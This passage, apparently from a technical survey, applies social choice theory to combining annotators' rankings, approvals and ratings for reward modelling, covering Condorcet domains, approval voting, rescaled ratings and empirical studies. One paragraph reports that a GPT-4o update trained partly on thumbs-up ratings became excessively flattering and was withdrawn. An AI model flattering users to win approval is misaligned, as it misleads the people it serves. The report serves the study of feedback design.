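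On many domains, another anonymous rule avoids this dependence. The developer fixes a default ranking, and the rule reverses the default order of a pair only if every annotator disagrees with that order. With the default abc, the rule fails only when everyone prefers c to a, someone reports cab, and someone else reports bca. It then puts a above b, b above c, and c above a. Excluding one of those two rankings for each set of three responses prevents this, whereas majority rule needs two exclusions. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, found that this unanimity rule works on a larger class of domains than any other if one requires independence but not neutrality. As under Sen's rule, every annotator has a veto, so in a large panel the developer's default decides nearly everything.

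Muller also conjectured that if a domain permits anonymous rules of his kind for every number of annotators from three up, it also permits a two-annotator rule whose fixed winners form an ordering. The unanimity rule would then work on that domain for any number of annotators. Sethuraman and colleagues still considered the conjecture unresolved in 2006.

When a rule must treat all responses alike, as well as all annotators, majority rule does at least as well as any alternative. Dasgupta and Maskin proved this in 2008 for rules that choose winners. They require Pareto optimality, anonymity, neutrality, a single winner except at rare ties, and independence, which means that a winner must still win after other options drop out. If any rule meets these requirements on a domain, majority rule does too. If a rule disagrees with majority rule, ties aside, on a domain where majority rule meets the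 requirements, then on some domain majority rule meets them and the other rule does not.

The first half of their argument is easiest to follow for rules that return an ordering. Suppose Condorcet's three rankings are available, and divide the annotators into ten equal blocks. Assume that one block's support is too little to put a response above another. Let one block report abc, one bca and eight cab:

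- Only one block prefers a to c, so c ranks above a.
- Only one block prefers b to a, so a ranks above b.
- By transitivity c ranks above b, even though two blocks prefer b.

Two blocks are therefore also too few. Moving blocks from cab to bca one at a time extends this to three blocks, and so on up to nine. But if nine blocks lose to one, then one block is enough, which contradicts the starting assumption. Assuming instead that one block is enough leads to a similar contradiction. So no neutral and anonymous rule of this kind works on a domain that contains Condorcet's rankings, and majority rule already works on domains without them.

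Other familiar rules need much more agreement. Under Dasgupta and Maskin's version of independence, the Borda count works only if, for every three responses, all annotators agree on which is best, on which is worst, or on which is in the middle, leaving at most two of the six rankings. Plurality rule, which chooses the response with the most first places, requires that one of every three responses never be the best of them. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, add the requirement that no coalition can gain by misreporting. If any rule meets the conditions on a domain, majority rule is then the only one that does.

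### How small these domains are

Exactly 2^(n−1) rankings of n responses fit a given line. The worst response must lie at one end of the line, and once it is removed, the next worst must lie at one end of what remains. This gives two choices at each step until one response is left. A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when the number of voters is odd. Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*, used a supercomputer to list all Condorcet domains that cannot be enlarged, for up to seven alternatives. *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) gives the maximum size for eight.

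| Responses | All strict rankings | Single-peaked on one line | Largest cycle-free set | Largest set as share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 9 | 38% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 17% |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 45 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 100 | 2% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 224 | 0.6% |

Some cycle-free sets are larger than any single-peaked set on the same responses. *An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains* (2025) recounts that Arrow described a wider class of cycle-free sets, which also contain at most 2^(n−1) rankings, and that such examples led to a conjecture that no cycle-free set could be larger. Peter Fishburn found larger sets by numbering the responses and restricting how any three of them can be ranked. If the middle number of the three is even, the response with that number is never the best of the three, and if it is odd, that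 response is never the worst. This construction gives the largest possible sets for four to seven responses, but for eight it gives 222 rankings, two short of the maximum.

For larger numbers of responses, the exact maximum is unknown. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026) constructs cycle-free sets of rankings whose size grows at least as fast as a constant times 2.198^n, where n is the number of responses. Ran Raz proved in 2000 that the maximum cannot exceed c^n for some constant c. The total number of rankings eventually outgrows any c^n, so the largest cycle-free share shrinks towards zero. The unanimity rule works on somewhat larger domains. Excluding the pattern cab from every three responses in the default order leaves 14 of the 24 rankings of four responses, but only 429 of the 5,040 rankings of seven.

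Some cycle-free sets cannot be enlarged even though they are far smaller than the maximum. For any number of responses from four upwards, there are sets of just four rankings where adding any fifth would allow a cycle. Akello-Egwell and colleagues counted 171,870,480 sets of seven-response rankings that cannot be enlarged, counting sets that differ only in the names of the responses as one. Each of these structures excludes at least 98 percent of the rankings of seven responses. Such percentages do not give the chance that a real panel fits a structure, because annotators do not choose their rankings at random.

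### Tests on real data

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such structure in language-model benchmarks. The "voters" were metrics, such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the alternatives were the models they ranked. The data came from the HELM evaluation suite and covered the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The team paired 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics. For each of the 3,486 combinations, they checked whether the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on each subject.

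The metrics' rankings of the models were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 combinations, or 41 percent. In 35 percent of combinations, the rankings were group-separable on every subject, meaning that any set of three or more models can be split in two so that every metric ranks one part entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which part comes first. In 13 percent, no two metrics disagreed on more than one pair of models on any subject. Each of these conditions guarantees that majority rule is transitive, though the first two do so only when the number of metrics is odd. Counting each subject in each combination separately, majority rule was transitive in 94 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for random rankings.

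The results depended heavily on which metrics voted. For sets of three metrics, the percentages of cases were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority rule transitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The first row is weak evidence of interesting structure because the accuracy metrics all check whether the output matches the correct answer and differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow. Small sets of models also make the test easy to pass. Three random rankings of three models are single-peaked on some line unless each model comes last in one of them, so they pass 78 percent of the time. The last row, where the metrics measure different things, is a better guide to annotators with different values.

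On OpenML, a separate collection of machine-learning results, only four of 80 data sets met one of the sufficient conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. In another 21, one model beat every other. Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing the majority relation directly when the structural conditions fail. Unless the structure is known in advance, a developer still needs a fallback for profiles that fail this test, and the resulting hybrid violates independence.

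No one seems to have published a comparable test on human rankings of language-model responses. In a large panel, the rankings would probably fail an exact test even if nearly all of them fit the structure. Suppose three responses lie on a line, and each of 100 annotators has a 2 percent chance of carelessly ranking the middle one last. The chance that nobody does so is 13 percent. The majority ordering of the other annotators would still survive if each of its margins were larger than the number of careless ballots. A more useful test would therefore find the smallest number of ballots that must be discarded to restore the structure, and compare it with the majority margins among the remaining ballots.

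## Approvals and other two-level judgements

A developer rarely knows in advance that rankings will fit a line or any other structure, but can ask a question that imposes one. For example, the developer can ask annotators only which responses are acceptable. These two-level reports satisfy extremal restriction, so majority rule stays transitive.

An annotator has dichotomous preferences if she divides the responses into two classes, prefers everything in the upper class to everything in the lower one, and is indifferent within each class. Indifference among all the responses also counts as dichotomous. An approval ballot, which lists the responses she finds acceptable, records such a preference. Elkind and Lackner (2015), in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, point out that approving everything and approving nothing express the same preference, since neither puts any response above another.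 Three responses therefore allow eight ballots but only seven dichotomous preferences. If ties are allowed, three responses can be ranked in thirteen ways, and the six that are not dichotomous are the rankings without ties.

### Why majority rule works

For any two responses a and b, annotators who approve both add one to each total, and those who approve neither add nothing. So a's lead in approvals equals the number who approve only a minus the number who approve only b, which is the majority margin. Response a therefore beats b by majority exactly when it has more approvals.

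Here are five annotators and four responses:

| Annotator | Approves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b |
| 2 | b |
| 3 | b, c |
| 4 | a, c, d |
| 5 | a, b, d |

Response b has four approvals, a has three, and c and d have two each. In the majority vote between a and b, annotators 2 and 3 prefer b, annotator 4 prefers a, and the other two are indifferent. Response b wins two votes to one, and this margin of one equals its lead in approvals.

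The majority relation orders responses by their approval totals, so it is complete and transitive whether the number of annotators is odd or even. Transitivity was the only condition that majority rule could fail, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions on two-level preferences. Approval voting here means ranking all responses by their totals, although the term usually means choosing the response with the most approvals.

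The rule produces many ties in small panels. With n annotators, a total can take only n + 1 values, so three annotators can separate ten responses into at most four levels.

### Other rules for two-level preferences

*A Note on the Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1964) gives several conditions that make majority rule consistent, generalising or modifying two of Arrow's. *Collectively rational voting rules for simple preferences* (Ju, 2011) identifies dichotomous preferences as one of Inada's domains. In another of Inada's domains, any three alternatives split into two parts, with everything in one part strictly preferred to everything in the other. *The Simple Majority Decision Rule* (Inada, 1969) again examines which domains keep majority rule consistent.

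These results left open whether other rules work equally well. Maniquet and Mongin's *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2014) proved that for dichotomous preferences over at least three alternatives, approval voting is the only anonymous rule that always produces a social ordering and satisfies independence, weak Pareto optimality and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference is the part of strong Pareto optimality that requires a tie between two alternatives when every annotator is indifferent between them. If the developer forbids annotators from being indifferent among all alternatives, the theorem needs at least four of them.

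The proof first shows that the rule must treat all responses alike. Take a profile in which annotators divide over c and d exactly as they divide over a and b, and everyone rates c the same as a and d the same as b. Pareto indifference makes c tie with a and d tie with b, so the rule must order c and d as it orders a and b. Independence extends this result to every profile with the same divisions. A similar argument works for pairs that share a response.

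One supporter must then be enough to put a above b if everyone else is indifferent. Suppose b ranks at least as high as a when only annotator 1 prefers a. Since the rule treats all annotators and all responses alike, the same holds for any single supporter and any pair. Now let annotator 2 prefer a to b as well. Place c at a's level for annotator 2 and at b's level for everyone else. Only annotator 1 prefers a to c, and only annotator 2 prefers c to b, so c ranks at least as high as a, and b at least as high as c. By transitivity, b ranks at least as high as a, so two supporters are not enough either. Adding supporters one at a time shows that even unanimous support is not enough, which contradicts weak Pareto optimality. Since one supporter is therefore enough, the same construction shows that several unopposed supporters are too.

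The remaining case is where annotators disagree. If equally many prefer a and b, the two must tie, because swapping the two groups' reports reverses the roles of a and b without changing the result. Suppose instead that three annotators prefer a to b and two prefer b to a. Suppose also that c is level with b for one of a's supporters and level with a for everyone else. Two annotators then prefer c to b and two prefer b to c, so b and c tie. Only one annotator distinguishes a from c, and she prefers a, so a ranks above c and therefore above b. The same argument works for any majority.

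In 1952, Kenneth May characterised majority rule for two alternatives using anonymity, neutrality and the requirement that extra support break a tie. Maniquet and Mongin observe that such a result needs two levels of preference rather than two alternatives. Ju (2010), in *Collective Choice for Simple Preferences*, had already singled out the same rule for dichotomous preferences, but assumed neutrality, which Maniquet and Mongin derive.

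They also give rules that show what happens without some of their conditions. Without Pareto indifference, a developer could give each response a head start of up to n − 1 approvals, for instance to favour shorter answers. Such a rule is still anonymous and independent, and a unanimous preference still prevails. Without independence, each annotator could have one vote to divide equally among the responses she approves, so approving more responses would reduce her support for each.

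### When the result must also have two levels

A developer may want to label each response acceptable or unacceptable instead of ranking responses by their totals. Maniquet and Mongin proved that if the collective preference must also be dichotomous, dictatorships are again the only rules that satisfy independence and weak Pareto optimality.

One natural rule puts the responses with the most approvals in the upper class and all others in the lower class. Suppose annotator 1 approves only a, and annotator 2 approves only c. Responses a and c tie for the most approvals, so a ranks above b. If annotator 1 now approves c as well, c alone has the most approvals, and a falls into the lower class with b. Neither annotator has changed her preference between a and b, so the rule violates independence.

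A quota, such as accepting every response that more than half of the annotators approve, also violates independence if ballots count only as preferences. Suppose annotator 1 approves a but not b, and two others are indifferent between them. If one of the others approves both responses and the other approves neither, a passes with two approvals and b fails with one. If the two others each approve both responses, a and b both pass. The annotators' preferences between a and b are the same in both cases. But if an approval is a judgement about the response itself, approving both differs from approving neither, and the quota rule satisfies independence, weak Pareto optimality and anonymity. The developer must then assume that "acceptable" means more than "better than the responses I rejected".

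### Two-level preferences over lotteries

Approval voting also extends to lotteries over responses. Under expected utility, an annotator gives each response a number and values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of these numbers. If her preferences are dichotomous, the numbers can be 1 for responses she approves and 0 for the rest, so she prefers whichever lottery is more likely to return a response she approves.

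In an appendix, Brandl and Brandt determine which expected-utility preferences permit an anonymous rule if the collective preference must also follow expected utility. They assume that annotators may be indifferent among all responses, that the reverse of every allowed preference is also allowed, and that renaming the responses does not change the set of allowed preferences. Under these assumptions, if an anonymous rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality and independence, every allowed preference sorts the responses into at most two levels. The theorem holds for any number of responses, but it is trivial for one or two, since no preference could then have more than two levels.

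If there are at least four responses, and annotators may report any two-level preference over any four of them, every rule that satisfies strong Pareto optimality and independence adds up approvals, with a positive weight for each annotator. Anonymity makes the weights equal, so approval voting is the only rule left.

With three responses, approval voting is no longer the only anonymous rule for lotteries. Suppose a has five approvals, b four and c one. Approval voting ranks b above an even chance of a or c, because 4 exceeds the average of 5 and 1. Brandl and Brandt describe another rule that places the middle response halfway between the other two whenever majority rule ranks all three strictly. This rule ties b with the lottery. Both rules order the individual responses the same way, as Maniquet and Mongin's theorem requires. Both of Brandl and Brandt's results also depend on the collective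 preference following expected utility, which their main theorems do not require.

### What a third level changes

Three grades, such as good, fair and poor, can express every ranking of three responses, including Condorcet's abc, bca and cab. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to any rule that uses only the order of the grades. The theorem still applies when there are more responses, even though three grades cannot strictly rank four of them. Its proof considers three responses at a time, and independence allows the others to have any grades.

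Brandl and Brandt's proof needs only two annotators with preferences; the others can be indifferent among all responses. If annotator 1 could win a disagreement with annotator 2 over one pair of responses, she could win their disagreements over every pair. Since annotators count equally, annotator 2 would have the same power, but they cannot both win the same disagreement. So any two responses they disagree about must tie. Now suppose annotator 1 ranks the responses a, b, c from best to worst, and annotator 2 ranks them c, a, b. They disagree about a and c and about b and c, so c ties with both a and b. By transitivity, a ties with b. But both annotators prefer a to b, so Pareto optimality requires a to rank above b.

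Even one three-level report can make majority rule fail. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses a > b > c and another approves only c. Majority rule then puts a above b but ties both with c, so the result is not a social ordering.

A full majority cycle requires at least three annotators to rank the three responses strictly. If a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each margin is at least 1, so the three margins sum to at least 3. A two-level ballot adds zero to this sum, because it adds the difference between two approvals to each margin, and these differences cancel around the cycle. Each of the strict rankings abc, bca and cab adds 1, and each of their reversals adds −1.

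Three annotators who rank all the responses can be enough to create a majority cycle, even if their rankings are identical. Suppose three annotators rank a first, b second and c third, two approve b and c, and two approve only c. Then a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 3 to 2, and c beats a by 4 to 3.

### What a thumbs-up can hide

A yes-or-no form guarantees two-level ballots, but annotators may still prefer some approved responses to others. Maniquet and Mongin warn that a voter who divides candidates into two groups can have a preference with more than two levels. Approval voting then still meets Arrow's conditions for the ballots, but it may violate them for the underlying preferences.

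Condorcet's three annotators show that the winner can depend on how many responses each person approves, even when the rankings stay the same. If each approves only her favourite, all three responses tie. If annotator 1, who ranks the responses abc, also approves her second choice, b wins with two approvals. If instead only annotator 2 approves her top two, c wins, and if only annotator 3 does, a wins. Approval ballots avoid the cycle by leaving out part of the ranking information that created it, so the order then depends on each annotator's standard for approval.

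Approval voting can miss a unanimous hidden preference in the same way, but it never reverses one. If everyone prefers a to b, anyone who approves b also approves a, so b cannot get more approvals than a. But the two tie if every annotator puts both on the same side of her line.

A line that moves with the other responses causes a more serious problem. Suppose three annotators privately score responses from 0 to 10, and approve those that score above the average of the responses in front of them. They see a and b with either a poor response c or an excellent response d:

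| Annotator | a | b | c | d | Approves from a, b, c | Approves from a, b, d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | a, b | a, d |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | a, b | a, d |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 | b | b, d |

b beats a by three approvals to two when c is present, but a beats b by two to one when d replaces c. No annotator has changed her opinion of a or b, yet replacing the third response has reversed their order. The counting rule still satisfies independence with respect to the ballots. The violation comes from how annotators turn opinions into ballots, so no other way of counting the same ballots would reliably remove it.

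A written standard, such as "the answer contains no factual error", gives annotators less reason to shift their cutoff for approval to suit the responses shown. Showing one response at a time removes direct comparison, although an annotator may still remember earlier responses. Annotators can have different standards without violating independence, as long as each annotator's standard stays fixed. Elkind and Lackner model such differences by placing voters and candidates on a line and letting each voter approve every candidate within a distance that may vary by voter.

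Approval voting also has defenders who do not assume two-level ballots. *Approval voting without ballot restrictions* characterises it by conditions that do not mention approval ballots, so other methods can be compared with it directly. The Borda count satisfies all of these conditions except one, called "no single voter overrides".

### Binary labels in training

A reward model can reproduce approval voting from yes-or-no labels. Suppose k of n annotators approve a response, and the model gives it a score s, meant to be the log-odds that an annotator approves. The usual loss for such labels is −k log σ(s) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(s)), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). When some but not all annotators approve, the loss is smallest at σ(s) = k/n. If every annotator judges every response and the model can fit each score freely, the scores rank responses by number of approvals.

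Training data rarely have this form, because an annotator usually judges only a few responses. Suppose ten lenient annotators judge response a and eight approve it, while ten strict annotators judge response b and five approve it. The model scores response a above response b, even if all twenty annotators prefer b. Assigning responses to annotators at random removes this bias on average but leaves sampling error. With ten labels and a true approval rate of 50 percent, the standard error of the observed rate is about 16 percentage points.

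Some methods train a language model directly on binary labels, without a separate reward model. One is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses responses marked desirable or undesirable and does not need two responses to the same prompt. But in some of their experiments, they made the labels by splitting pairwise comparisons, marking the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. Such labels are not approvals in the sense of Maniquet and Mongin's theorem, because a response's label depends on the response it was compared with. A good response is marked undesirable if it loses to a better one.

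Chat products collect binary labels from users, who decide for themselves which responses to rate. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Approval voting would not correct for a preference for agreeable answers, because it counts approvals regardless of the reasons for them.

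A developer can test whether approvals are stable by showing annotators the same response twice, once alongside weak responses and once alongside strong ones. If approvals change more often than they do when the accompanying responses stay the same, annotators are probably judging responses relative to one another.

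## Numerical ratings

A rating form records more than a full ranking, unlike an approval form, which avoids majority cycles by recording less. An annotator who scores responses a, b and c as 9, 7 and 2 out of 10 reports their order and that b is much closer to a than to c. Whether a rule can use this extra information depends on whether a 7 from one annotator means the same as a 7 from another.

### Adding scores

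In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule takes numbers instead of rankings. Each annotator has a utility function, which assigns a number to every response, and the rule turns the list of these functions into a social ordering. Independence now means that the social order of responses a and b can depend only on everyone's numbers for a and b.

If the numbers mean the same for everyone, the rule can add them and rank responses by their totals. This always produces a social ordering. The totals don't depend on who supplied which number, so the rule is anonymous. If someone scores a above b and nobody scores b above a, then a has the larger total, so strong Pareto optimality holds. A response's total depends only on its own scores, so independence holds too. The rule works for any scores annotators report. Other rules are also possible, such as ranking responses by the lowest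 score anyone gives them, in the spirit of John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst off.

Adding ratings requires a one-point difference to mean the same for every annotator, though the scales need not match in other ways. If one annotator scores everything two points higher, every total rises by two and the order stays the same. But suppose that, on a five-point scale, one annotator rates response a at 5 and response b at 1, while three cautious annotators each rate a at 3 and b at 4. Response a wins by 14 to 13, although three of the four annotators prefer b. The rule ignores who cast each ballot, yet the annotator who spreads her scores most has the most influence.

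A reward model trained to minimise squared error ranks responses by their average rating if every annotator rates every response and the model can fit each score freely, because the average is the value that minimises that error. If each annotator rates only some responses, differences in generosity no longer cancel out, and a response gains from having lenient annotators, as with approvals.

### When each annotator's scale is arbitrary

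Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Even if preferences differ in strength, he saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. On this view, the zero and unit of each annotator's scores are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying an annotator's scores by a positive number and adding a constant should therefore not change a rule's result, even if the numbers differ between annotators. Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds under this requirement.

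To see why, compare two profiles:

| | Profile 1: a | Profile 1: b | Profile 2: a | Profile 2: b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 15 | 9 | 8 |

Adding the scores puts b ahead in profile 1 and a ahead in profile 2. But the profile 2 scores for a and b can be obtained from those in profile 1 by doubling annotator 1's scores and subtracting 13, and halving annotator 2's scores and adding 3. If scales are arbitrary, this rescaling must not change the order of a and b. Independence then requires the same order in profile 2, whatever the annotators think of other responses, and adding the scores fails this requirement.

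The same method links any two profiles if each annotator ranks a and b the same way in both, because a suitable rescaling turns any two scores into any other two in the same order. So the rule can use only each annotator's ranking of a and b, and Arrow's theorem applies.

The argument needs both assumptions. Rescaling does not remove all the information in three scores. If an annotator rates a, b and c at 9, 7 and 2, then b lies five sevenths of the way from c to a under any rescaling. A rule could use that fraction to judge how strongly the annotator prefers a to b, but independence forbids this because the fraction depends on c's score.

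### Preferences that follow expected utility

A developer can measure such fractions by asking about lotteries. If an annotator is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of a and a 30 percent chance of c, then under expected utility theory, b's utility is 70 percent of the way from c's to a's. Her answers determine the relative strengths of her own preferences, but they do not show whether the whole range from c to a matters more to her than to other people.

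In 1967 Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would still hold with this richer information. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture for continuous rules and stated that it fails without continuity. Their theorem requires at least four alternatives and a collective preference that also follows expected utility. According to Brandl and Brandt, Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1980 that the continuity assumption is unnecessary. This conflicts with Schmeidler and Kalai's statement unless the two claims rest on slightly different conditions.

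The conflict does not matter when annotators count equally and independence covers pairs. An expected-utility annotator who prefers a to b ranks lotteries between them by the probability of a. Her preferences over these lotteries therefore reveal only her ranking of a and b, so under independence the rule can again use only rankings. By Arrow's theorem, some annotator then dictates the order of the individual responses, which anonymity rules out. This argument requires only three responses and does not assume continuity.

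The fourth alternative matters because Schmeidler and Kalai define dictatorship more narrowly, as a collective preference that copies one annotator's preferences over all lotteries. With three responses, a rule could copy annotator 1's order but always place the middle response halfway between the other two. The rule would ignore how strongly she prefers one response to another, so she would not be a dictator in this sense. With four responses ranked abcd, this rule fails because b would have to lie halfway between a and c and also halfway between a and d.

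### Putting everyone on the same range

A common remedy for differing scales is to rescale each annotator's scores so that her worst response gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then add the rescaled scores. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It is anonymous and Pareto optimal, and each annotator's choice of scale does not affect it, so by Sen's result it must violate independence.

Brandl and Brandt give an example with two annotators, whose utilities for responses a, b and c are (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1, 0). Response a leads b in total utility by 4/3 to 1. If the first annotator's utility for b rises to 1/2, b leads by 3/2 to 4/3, although the first annotator still prefers a to b and the second still prefers b to a.

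The same reversal can happen when nobody changes a rating of either response:

| | Ratings of a, b, c | After stretching to 0–1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1, before | 10, 8, 8 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Annotator 1, after | 10, 8, 6 | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| Annotator 2, throughout | 4, 10, 1 | 1/3, 1, 0 |

Annotator 1 lowered only her rating of c. This doubles the range of her ratings, so her two-point preference for a over b counts half as much, and b overtakes a. Adding the original ratings would put b ahead by 18 to 14 both before and after this change.

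Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that relative utilitarianism satisfies a weaker form of independence. It requires only that removing an alternative not change the ranking of the others if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over them. Removing such an alternative cannot change anyone's highest or lowest score. Adding a duplicate response therefore doesn't change the order of the others, but adding one unusually bad response can.

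Another option is to normalise over an annotator's whole workload. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot response with another, and divided each labeller's answers by that labeller's standard deviation. In a large dataset, a single bad response barely affects this divisor. However, an annotator's influence on one prompt depends on her answers to all the others. The method also assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong on average, so it amplifies small differences reported by someone who cares little about any of the choices.

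### Verbal grades and medians

A developer can try to establish a common scale before annotators give their ratings, instead of correcting the scales afterwards. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that voters grade each candidate in ordinary words, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible. The simplest form of their rule ranks candidates by median grade, which is the middle grade when all of a candidate's grades are put in order.

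The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of people, median grading satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions restated for grades. A response's median depends only on its own grades, and if everyone grades a above b, a has the higher median. The rule is also anonymous, but it fails strong Pareto optimality. Suppose three annotators grade a excellent, good and acceptable, and grade b good, good and poor, respectively. Two of them grade a higher and nobody grades b higher, yet both medians are "good". Balinski and Laraki's full method, majority judgement, breaks such ties by removing one median grade from each response and comparing what is left. When two grades are left, it uses the lower one, so a wins with "acceptable" against "poor".

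The median does not depend on how far apart two grades are, and an annotator who already grades above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. A reward model can also learn medians by minimising absolute error, just as it learns averages by minimising squared error.

The main objection is that people may apply the same words by different standards. Suppose 5 stands for excellent and 1 for terrible, and annotator 3 can be lenient or strict:

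| | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Annotator 3, if lenient | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 3, if strict | 2 | 1 |
| Median, if annotator 3 is lenient | 4 | 3 |
| Median, if annotator 3 is strict | 2 | 3 |

Annotator 3 prefers a to b by one grade in both cases, but a wins only if she is lenient. Adding the scores would put b ahead by two points either way. Medians thus avoid assumptions about the gaps between grades, but differences in strictness can change the winner, which doesn't happen when scores are added.

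Michael Morreau argued in 2016 that if people's thresholds for each grade may differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. The reasoning resembles the rescaling argument, since someone who ranks a above b might report "excellent" and "good", or "acceptable" and "poor", depending on her thresholds.

Balinski and Laraki reply that voters must share a "common language" of grades, but Morreau notes that they do not say precisely what this means. The reply is more promising for annotation than for elections, because a developer can define each grade with examples and train annotators to apply it. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover such graded ballots.

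### Evidence on shared scales

Evidence on whether annotators share a scale is limited and mostly indirect, and the most detailed comes from art. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts scored the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that an average rating mixes differences in quality with differences in how annotators use the scale.

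The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of category and quality. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when both methods used the same number of judgements.

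Zhao and colleagues present this gap as a sign that comparisons reduce differences in how experts use the scale. But Kendall's W depends only on how each expert ranks the paintings, so it would not fall just because one expert was uniformly stricter than another. Ties may explain part of the gap, because five scores cannot separate 50 paintings.

Zhao and colleagues also found that ratings supply information missing from comparisons within each category, such as whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting. To put the categories on a common scale, they used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed reference points. A developer could do the same with reference responses that every annotator rates.

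Annotators can also use little more than the two ends of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding, and more than 85 percent of the ratings were 1 or 5. Averaging such ratings is close to counting approvals.

Human and AI annotators may also use a scale differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1 to 7. The human annotators gave many responses a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5 percent of the time.

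Whitfill and Slocum checked their scale by pooling the five labellers' normalised payments. The pooled distribution had a single peak and thin tails, which they took as a sign that normalisation had caused no problem overall. This is a weak test because dividing by the standard deviation gives every labeller's payments the same spread, whether or not the labellers care equally about the responses.

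### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Developers often collect ratings but rarely train on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common practice as training on relative judgements and using ratings as additional information. Even when annotators say how much better one response is, developers often keep only which response won. Some projects collect both ratings and rankings. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of Long Ouyang and colleagues, whose annotators in 2022 scored a group of responses and then ranked them.

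Bansal and colleagues tested whether the two formats lead to the same preferences. They converted ratings into comparisons, treating equal scores as a tie, and checked them against separately collected comparisons of the same responses. For 500 pairs judged by people, the formats disagreed 59 percent of the time:

| Result | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Same response preferred in both formats | 27.3% |
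| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% |
| Opposite responses preferred | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from ties. When both formats picked a winner, they picked the same one 66 percent of the time.

People are also inconsistent when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The tasks differ and the sample is small, but these results suggest that ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons.

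### Training on each format

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. Each model then chose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Human evaluators judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, on 553 instructions. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

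| How people evaluated the responses | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The model trained on comparisons did much better when people compared responses, but the model trained on ratings did slightly better when people rated them. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied all the training labels, so the experiment compares the two formats for a single annotator and avoids the problem of annotators using the rating scale differently.

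Whitfill and Slocum tested graded comparisons, which measure the difference between two scores. Adding these differences across annotators ranks responses in the same order as adding scores, so it still requires a common unit, but an annotator's generosity cancels out even if she doesn't rate every response. Labellers took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer to state this difference as a payment than to just choose the better response.

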